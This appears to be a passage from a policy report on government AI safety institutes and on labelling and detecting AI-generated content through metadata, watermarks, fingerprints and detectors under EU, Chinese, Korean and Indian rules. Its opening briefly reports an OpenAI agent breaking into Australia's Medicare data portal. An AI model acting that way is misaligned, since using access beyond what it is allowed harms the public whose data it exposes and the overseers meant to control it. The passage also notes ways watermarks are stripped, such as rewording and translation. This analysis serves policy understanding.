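The Australian government did not learn through these arrangements that an OpenAI agent had broken into its portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI told the government only in September, by a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

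On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the institute would carry out the checks and the regulator would enforce the rules. The government plans to bring the standards to parliament in 2027.

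This is close to what British MPs proposed a week later, with separate bodies for testing and enforcement. It would also greatly change the institute's job. A branch that advises colleagues can choose a few questions and say it is unsure about the rest, but an examiner whose report may lead to a penalty has to test every model the law covers, on time, and defend its method against a company's lawyers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the people to do this would come from, which is a fair question given the institute's present budget.

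Ministers also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm, for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from engaging in harmful conduct. If parliament created this offence, the institute's tests might help show in court what a careful developer would have known.

### China

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

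The Chinese association's relation to the state is less clear than that of the other institutes. Several members are public bodies or depend on public money, and the association could hardly speak for China abroad without official approval. But it is not a government department, and no known Chinese law gives it the tasks and powers of a national testing body. Its members can advise officials through their own connections, which may matter more than anything the association does in its own name.

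The association has presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. People who accept that description say that its members have expertise and that foreign researchers need someone on the Chinese side to talk to about dangerous capabilities. By that standard it resembles France's federation or India's hub, neither of which is a single laboratory.

Those who doubt the comparison note that in its first months the association mainly represented Chinese experts internationally, while individual members continued to do the testing. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also develops models, so it may have an interest in the test results. China is also not in the international network.

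Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "counterpart". A foreign institute has good reason to contact the association if it wants to discuss how to measure loss of control. To find out who in Beijing could require a developer to fix a model, a foreign government should look to the authorities that regulate AI services and set China's labelling rules.

### What governments gain and what they give up

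Building an institute on existing bodies can save a lot of time. Australia went from announcement to its first reported tests in about five months, and France had an experienced testing laboratory from the start. India's partners could start at once on projects they already understood, but the government still had to turn those projects into something a regulator could use.

Governments also get help from people they might not be able to hire. A professor can work on a safety problem for two years without leaving her university, and an intelligence analyst can help with a cyber test without moving to a civilian ministry. Outside researchers bring some independence. The White House could tell the American centre to stop publishing its reviews, but a Canadian minister would find it harder to silence a dozen university groups funded through CIFAR. The government could still decline to renew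 their funding.

Responsibility is hard to locate in a federation of existing bodies. If an Inria researcher found a model giving useful help with attacks on hospital networks, ANSSI would know how to warn the hospitals, but the security secretariat might want the details kept secret, and the enterprise directorate might already be talking to the developer about an investment. The warning could arrive late even if each body did its own part properly. A single institute would face the same conflicts, but its director would have to settle them and could later be asked to explain the decision.

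Australia has tried to deal with this by making one team responsible for following up on risks, but it has also added new bodies. IDM reports that the prime minister is setting up an Office of AI in his own department, and that critics complain it is unclear who will coordinate the government's various AI safety priorities. A separate regulator would at least settle who enforces the rules for developers.

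Lack of access to frontier models is the more serious weakness. In April 2026, Canada, France, India and Australia had reportedly not received Anthropic's Mythos, so they had to rely on what the British institute published or passed on about it. Sharing agreements help, but a country that has only a summary of someone else's test cannot investigate its own questions, such as whether the safeguards work in Hindi or whether the model can break into the software its hospitals use.

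Any of these institutes can test a model with public weights for as long as its computers and staff allow. The developer of a closed model has less to gain from cooperating with several small teams than with one large team that can find faults its own staff missed.

France may have a way round this through the EU's AI Office. French specialists might examine a model for the office as outside experts, but the European Commission would decide whether to evaluate the model and whom to appoint. Australia is proposing to create the power itself. Whether a developer would accept Australian checks or delay its release there may depend on how much it wants the Australian market and whether the institute can finish testing one model before the next comes out.

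## Authenticating AI-generated content

The US institute started in 2023 with the task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which most later institutes never received. To authenticate a file, an examiner has to find out who or what made it, often without knowing where it came from.

Proving that a file is synthetic and proving that it is genuine are different problems. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar's *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (2026), detection tools caught it because it carried an invisible watermark. When McConnell's office released a real photograph a few days later, some tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability of it, but none could show that the picture was genuine. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic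 Content* (2024) uses "content authentication" only for showing that content is genuine, while most of the laws below deal with showing that it is synthetic.

### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, written by and named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group led by technology companies.

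When a camera or an AI image generator that supports the C2PA standard produces a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements such as which tool made the picture and when. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that points to the old one, so a reader can follow the chain back to the first manifest.

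The main weakness of a provenance manifest is that it is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost. Many apps drop metadata when they compress or convert a file, and a screenshot keeps none of the original's metadata. A missing manifest therefore does not show whether a picture is real.

A valid manifest shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but the signer can be mistaken or dishonest, and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. NIST warns that technical proof of origin can create false trust when someone presents a real picture out of context.

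Newsrooms have found the standard hard to adopt. At a workshop that Schellmann and Kshirsagar helped to organise in June 2026, participants said that it affects every step from the camera to the reader's screen, and that each step needs repeated testing.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. An image watermark consists of tiny changes to the pixels, and an audio watermark consists of changes to the frequencies. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that software can still detect a good image watermark after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the picture.

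A developer can watermark text by adjusting the model's choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible candidates for the next token. Raschka describes how the system combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random, then slightly favours candidates with better scores. The result reads like ordinary prose, but someone with the key can recompute the scores and see that favoured tokens appear more often than chance would explain.

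A simple version of the scheme shows how the test works. Suppose the key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and a text has 200 tokens. A person who knows nothing of the key will pick favoured tokens about a quarter of the time, which gives 200 × 0.25 = 50. The detector finds 90. The z-score measures how far this is from chance, in standard deviations:

z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

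The probability that chance alone would produce 90 or more is less than one in a billion. Developers use more elaborate schemes, but these also compare a count or score with what chance would produce.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. In a text of 50 tokens with the same 45% share of favoured tokens, z falls to about 3.3, because it grows with the square root of the length. A detector with that threshold would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million short texts written by people. Editing also weakens the signal. If an author revises the 200-token text so heavily that half the tokens return to chance, the expected count of favoured tokens drops from 90 to 70 and z again falls to about 3.3. Infostart reports that reworking or translating a text can remove the pattern altogether, which makes rewording the main way text watermarks fail.

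Even a text watermark that works perfectly can mislead, because it shows that a model chose the words but not who did the thinking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who asks Claude to tidy or translate her own draft may get a document that tests as AI-generated. Similarly, a teacher who treats a positive result as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse a student who used a chatbot to correct his grammar.

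Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind, and applies it worldwide. Anthropic says that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and does not identify users. Critics replied that influencing word choice must make the writing worse. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts. The effect on longer texts is probably small, because the method only influences the choice between words that were already plausible. A watermark would be harder to hide in text that allows little choice of words, such as a quotation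 or a list of dates.

### Stored fingerprints

A provider can also keep a record of what its system has made. For pictures and sound, the provider reduces each output to a fingerprint, a compact description that stays similar after small changes to the file. For text, it may log the output itself. When someone submits a suspicious file, the provider looks for a close match in the record.

If a provider identifies AI-generated content by checking it against stored records of its models' output, there is nothing in the file to strip out. But a provider can recognise only what it has stored, so the method fails for content from other companies, from models people run on their own computers, and from any period whose records the provider has deleted. A large store of people's private generations is itself a risk. In 2024 NIST mentioned the method only in a footnote, noting that researchers had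 not yet studied it much.

### Detectors

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as odd lighting or unnatural patterns in a voice. They work without the cooperation of whoever made the file, so they are the only one of the four methods that could catch a forger who uses an unmarked model. Their main failure is flagging authentic content as AI-generated.

Suppose a platform checks one million items, of which 1% are synthetic. The detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones.

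| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flagged items, 9,000 are synthetic, or about 15%. A moderator who removed everything the detector flagged would take down more than five genuine items for each synthetic one. For 90% of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

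The same detector's flags are much more reliable in a selected group of files where fakes are common. If half the items that reach a fact-checker are synthetic, about 95% of those the detector flags will be synthetic. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use until the buyer knows how common fakes are among the files she will check.

A probability is also hard for journalists to use. Journalists at the June workshop said that a 70% probability that a picture is not AI-generated did not help them, because they need to decide whether to publish it and often cannot explain how the tool reached its number. The same uncertainty helps people who want to discredit a true report, since they can claim that any inconvenient photograph is AI-generated.

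### How well the methods hold up

Published measurements support using the methods together, but not expecting too much of them. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind researchers compared nearly 20 million Gemini answers, some watermarked and some not, and reported that users rated the two groups about equally. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably reduce quality, but little evidence that it would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. In a research contest at the NeurIPS conference the same year, the winning team removed about 95% of a set of image watermarks with little visible damage. Most people wouldn't put in as much effort as the contestants did, but a state or a criminal group could.

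Detectors also perform worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected fakes circulating online and found that open-source detectors scored 45–50% lower on them, by a standard measure, than on older academic test sets. Commercial tools did better. Detectors learn to recognize traces of the generators in their training data, but people keep switching to new generators.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested a related technology, commercial systems that check a person's identity remotely. According to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, the median system detected 87% of fraudulent identity documents. The median system for detecting false faces presented to the camera caught 53% of attempts that used the most successful attack. About one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. These results are not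 about deepfakes, but they show that a single accuracy figure is inadequate, because a system can look secure by rejecting many legitimate users.

### The American task and its disappearance

Section 4.5 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the commerce secretary to report on existing and possible standards and techniques for purposes including authenticating content and tracking its origin, labelling synthetic content, detecting it, and preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The report was to go to the White House budget director and the national security adviser, according to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. The order also called for guidance on how agencies should label and authenticate the government's own content.

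NIST published a draft of NIST AI 100-4, a survey of techniques for authenticating AI-generated content, on 29 April 2024, and the US AI Safety Institute released the final version on 20 November. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, described it as the institute's first guidance on synthetic content. NIST wrote that nobody had fully examined how well many of the methods worked, that most might be years from wide use on mobile phones, and that none was a complete solution alone. It recommended combining methods, such as a robust watermark to survive copying and signed metadata to carry more detail if it arrives intact.

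The institute had therefore described what a standard might cover but had not written one. The centre's mandate stopped including the task in June 2025 and still omitted it in late November 2026, though the House draft described earlier would restore it.

No public document assigns the task to another unit. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which tested software for detecting manipulated media before the institute existed, is the most likely to take it on. In 2024 the laboratory launched NIST GenAI, a series of evaluations in which some teams submit systems that generate content and others submit systems that try to recognise it. This design has an advantage over a fixed collection of fakes because it tests detectors against new generators in each round. But the evaluations do not set out how companies should mark their output, and the laboratory has no instruction to develop standards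 for that like the one the institute received in 2023.

Homeland Security's 2026 tests of identity systems add a category for detecting AI-generated impersonations, including in video calls, and the department planned to accept systems from December. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* reports that the department also planned to collect examples of real attacks from organisations that have seen them. The results should be more useful to a bank that opens accounts online than to a voter who wants to know whether a recording of a candidate is real.

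### Europe's rules on marking

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Deployers, the organisations that use these systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

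The duties began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output, and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that this transition has ended. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt and that nobody has to label content made before August. Fines can be as high as those for model providers.

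The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers guidance on what counts as adequate marking. It is separate from the code on frontier models. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission and the AI Board have since accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

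Signatories promise to mark pictures, sound, video, and text inside a file such as a PDF in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and texts of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) do not need one. Stored fingerprints are optional, and a provider may not rely on them alone. Detectors that look for accidental traces are also optional, because the drafters judged them too immature to meet the legal requirements.

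Earlier drafts were stricter in places. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the second draft required images, sound and video to carry a watermark that the public could read. In the final text, such a watermark is one of several ways to meet a different requirement, that providers' detection tools work together.

Signatories must offer a way to check content for their marks, normally free of charge. For watermarks in plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators. This restriction is sensible because untrained people can do harm by acting on an unreliable result, but someone accused on the basis of a test may have no way to repeat it.

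#### Many detectors, one picture

A fact-checker who finds an unlabelled picture does not know which provider's detector to use. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to solve this problem. They can adopt a common method for querying detectors, put a public marker in the content that identifies the right detector, share a detector with other providers, or devise an equally good alternative.

A signpost or another way to select the right detector would save time and reduce errors. Suppose 100 providers each run a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, and that their errors are independent. If the fact-checker runs a genuine picture through all of them, the chance that at least one wrongly identifies it as its provider's output is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. One hundred is a realistic number of providers, since 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers by 18 November,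 according to the European Commission, though many probably share the same tools. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had earlier refused to sign the code on frontier models.

#### Who writes the standard, and who checks?

Only signed metadata has an established technical standard. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, interprets the code's passage on richer provenance information as referring to C2PA and related metadata. The drafters acknowledge that watermarks still need standards and encourage signatories to help write them.

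The lack of agreed tests is more serious. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marking with their own internal methods. They must measure error rates and resistance to ordinary editing and deliberate attack, but the code sets no thresholds. Two companies could therefore mean very different things by a "robust" watermark. Outside experts may take part in the tests if the company invites them.

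According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed the drafters, organised their consultations and will review the code at least every two years. It may also endorse benchmarks. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the office is responsible for the systems under its own supervision. The office has a larger role in content authentication than any other body in the international network, but it acts mostly as a convener and regulator, and its model testers have no stated duty to try to break watermarks.

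WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objected in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) that the draft made recording a file's edit history optional, apparently to protect privacy. It wanted companies to record which tools and operations had changed a file, while protecting information that could identify the person who made it. The final code still only encourages companies to keep this fuller record. WITNESS's distinction seems right, because a video of police violence is more useful as evidence if investigators can see how it was edited, but the witness who filmed it may be in danger if they can identify her.

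Deployers can use three EU icons to label content. In tests with users in several countries, versions with words were clearer and easier to notice. Google signed the code but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices might confuse people. Labels could also lose their meaning if they appear on every photograph slightly brightened with an AI tool, as well as on fabricated ones.

### China, South Korea and India

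The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* names China, South Korea and India among the countries that have begun to make or enforce similar rules. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Europe's. They require an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a video, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and names the service provider.

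The Chinese rules also require platforms to check for these marks. A platform that finds an implicit label must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label, but the uploader declares the content synthetic or the platform detects signs of AI, it must attach a more tentative notice. Duties therefore fall on the platforms that distribute content as well as the services that generate it, while Article 50 places its duties on providers and deployers. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the measures with three other agencies. A mandatory national standard, prepared through the country's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the form of the labels. Compulsory metadata can help expose fraud, but it could also help the authorities trace satirists and others whose content they dislike.

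Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. For realistic fake sound, images or video, people must be able to recognise the notice clearly. For other content, the government's decree also allows a machine-readable mark, as long as the company tells the user about it. The science ministry enforces the rule with fines of up to 30 million won, but has promised companies the grace period described earlier. The maximum fine is tiny compared with European ones, so large companies will probably respond more to embarrassment and the ministry's orders.

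India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic pictures, sound or video must label the result prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The electronics ministry dropped an earlier proposal that a label cover at least 10% of a picture. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content and must use technical measures to check their answers. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

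The duty to check users' declarations raises the base-rate problem again. If synthetic posts are a small share of uploads, an Indian platform that uses a detector to check every declaration will wrongly flag many honest users' posts as synthetic. The platform may accept these errors because missing a fake is riskier for it than mislabelling a genuine photograph.

| Jurisdiction | Marking duty in force | Source of the technical details | Part of the safety institute |
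|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | A code by independent experts; an industry standard for metadata | The AI Office organised the drafting, reviews the code and enforces some of the rules |
| China | 1 September 2025 | A mandatory national standard | None stated for the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | The government's decree and ministry guidance | None among its six listed functions |
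| India | 20 February 2026 | The ministry's rules, which name no single technical standard | None in the rules; related research projects |

### Institutes that study the problem

Singapore's institute treats authentication as a field of research, which it calls content assurance. Its host centre's earlier work on protecting private data is relevant because checking a confidential document for a watermark may require uploading it to the company that runs the detector. The EU's code encourages companies to find ways of checking content without reading it, and a university group could work on this without access to any frontier model. The institute shares the field with a separate Singaporean body, the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which develops tools to detect deepfakes.

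India's AI mission funds several projects on this problem. One group at the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras is building a framework for detecting deepfakes. Another, in Mandi, works with a state forensic service on fake recordings and forged signatures, and researchers in Kharagpur are developing a system to recognise cloned voices in real time. The forensic partnership is promising because a laboratory that gives evidence has to explain its error rate to a judge. India's new rules are written as if platforms already had the tools they need, and these projects could supply them.

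The international network made synthetic content a priority at its first meeting. Members published a research agenda, and governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for the work. The joint exercises described earlier focused on other topics. A joint test of whether one provider's watermark survives everyday use in ten languages would suit the network well, particularly because the languages differ in how many plausible next words a writer can choose from.

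Britain placed the practical work outside its AI Security Institute. In February 2026 the government announced a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors against fraud, impersonation and abuse material, after a four-day exercise hosted by Microsoft with more than 350 participants. The Paypers' *UK develops deepfake detection framework* mentions police and intelligence partners but describes no role for the institute, although its priorities include fraud and child sexual abuse. The government estimates that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023.

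### Does the task belong in a safety institute?

The best reason to give this job to a safety institute is the gap in the EU's code, which leaves companies to judge their own watermarks against their own tests, so outsiders can't easily compare them. An institute already knows how to test similar safeguards. It could give a skilled team a fixed amount of time to defeat a watermark, measure how often the mark survives, and publish the rate without the method. It could also measure how often a detector mislabels human writing as AI-generated. A company might let an institute examine a secret key that it would never give to a newspaper.

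An institute that receives a new image or voice generator before release could also check whether existing detectors recognise its output. If they don't, the institute could warn the police or banks, which currently find out when the first fakes arrive.

One argument against having safety institutes study content labels is that they have limited staff. It is hard to argue that South Korea's six evaluators should leave tests for weapons or cyber-attacks to study labels on advertisements. The work also requires different skills, because it involves finding out whether tired people notice an icon while scrolling on their phones, or whether labelling a false video makes people trust unlabelled ones more. Consumer agencies and media researchers know more about this than experts on model security.

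Deciding which altered pictures deserve a warning also carries political risk, because it quickly leads to arguments about misinformation and free speech. The American and British governments have both steered their institutes away from such arguments. An institute that labels political content could lose support for its tests of biological risk. It can avoid most of this danger by measuring whether marks survive and leaving decisions about particular posts to others.

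A common format also needs agreement among camera makers, software companies, publishers and platforms in many countries. Standards bodies exist to reach such agreements, and a government institute that wrote its own format would give newsrooms one more to support. The institute's test results would still be valuable to the people negotiating a standard, who now argue about robustness using each company's private figures.

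It would be sensible for standards bodies to handle formats, consumer and media regulators to handle labels, and the institutes or, in the United States, NIST's laboratory to handle adversarial testing. The testing would need only a small team, which could examine the few watermarking methods that most providers share instead of every product. The results would do little for someone in the position of McConnell's office, with a real photograph that nobody believes. That person needs a camera that signs its pictures, a publisher that preserves the record, and readers who know what the signature means.
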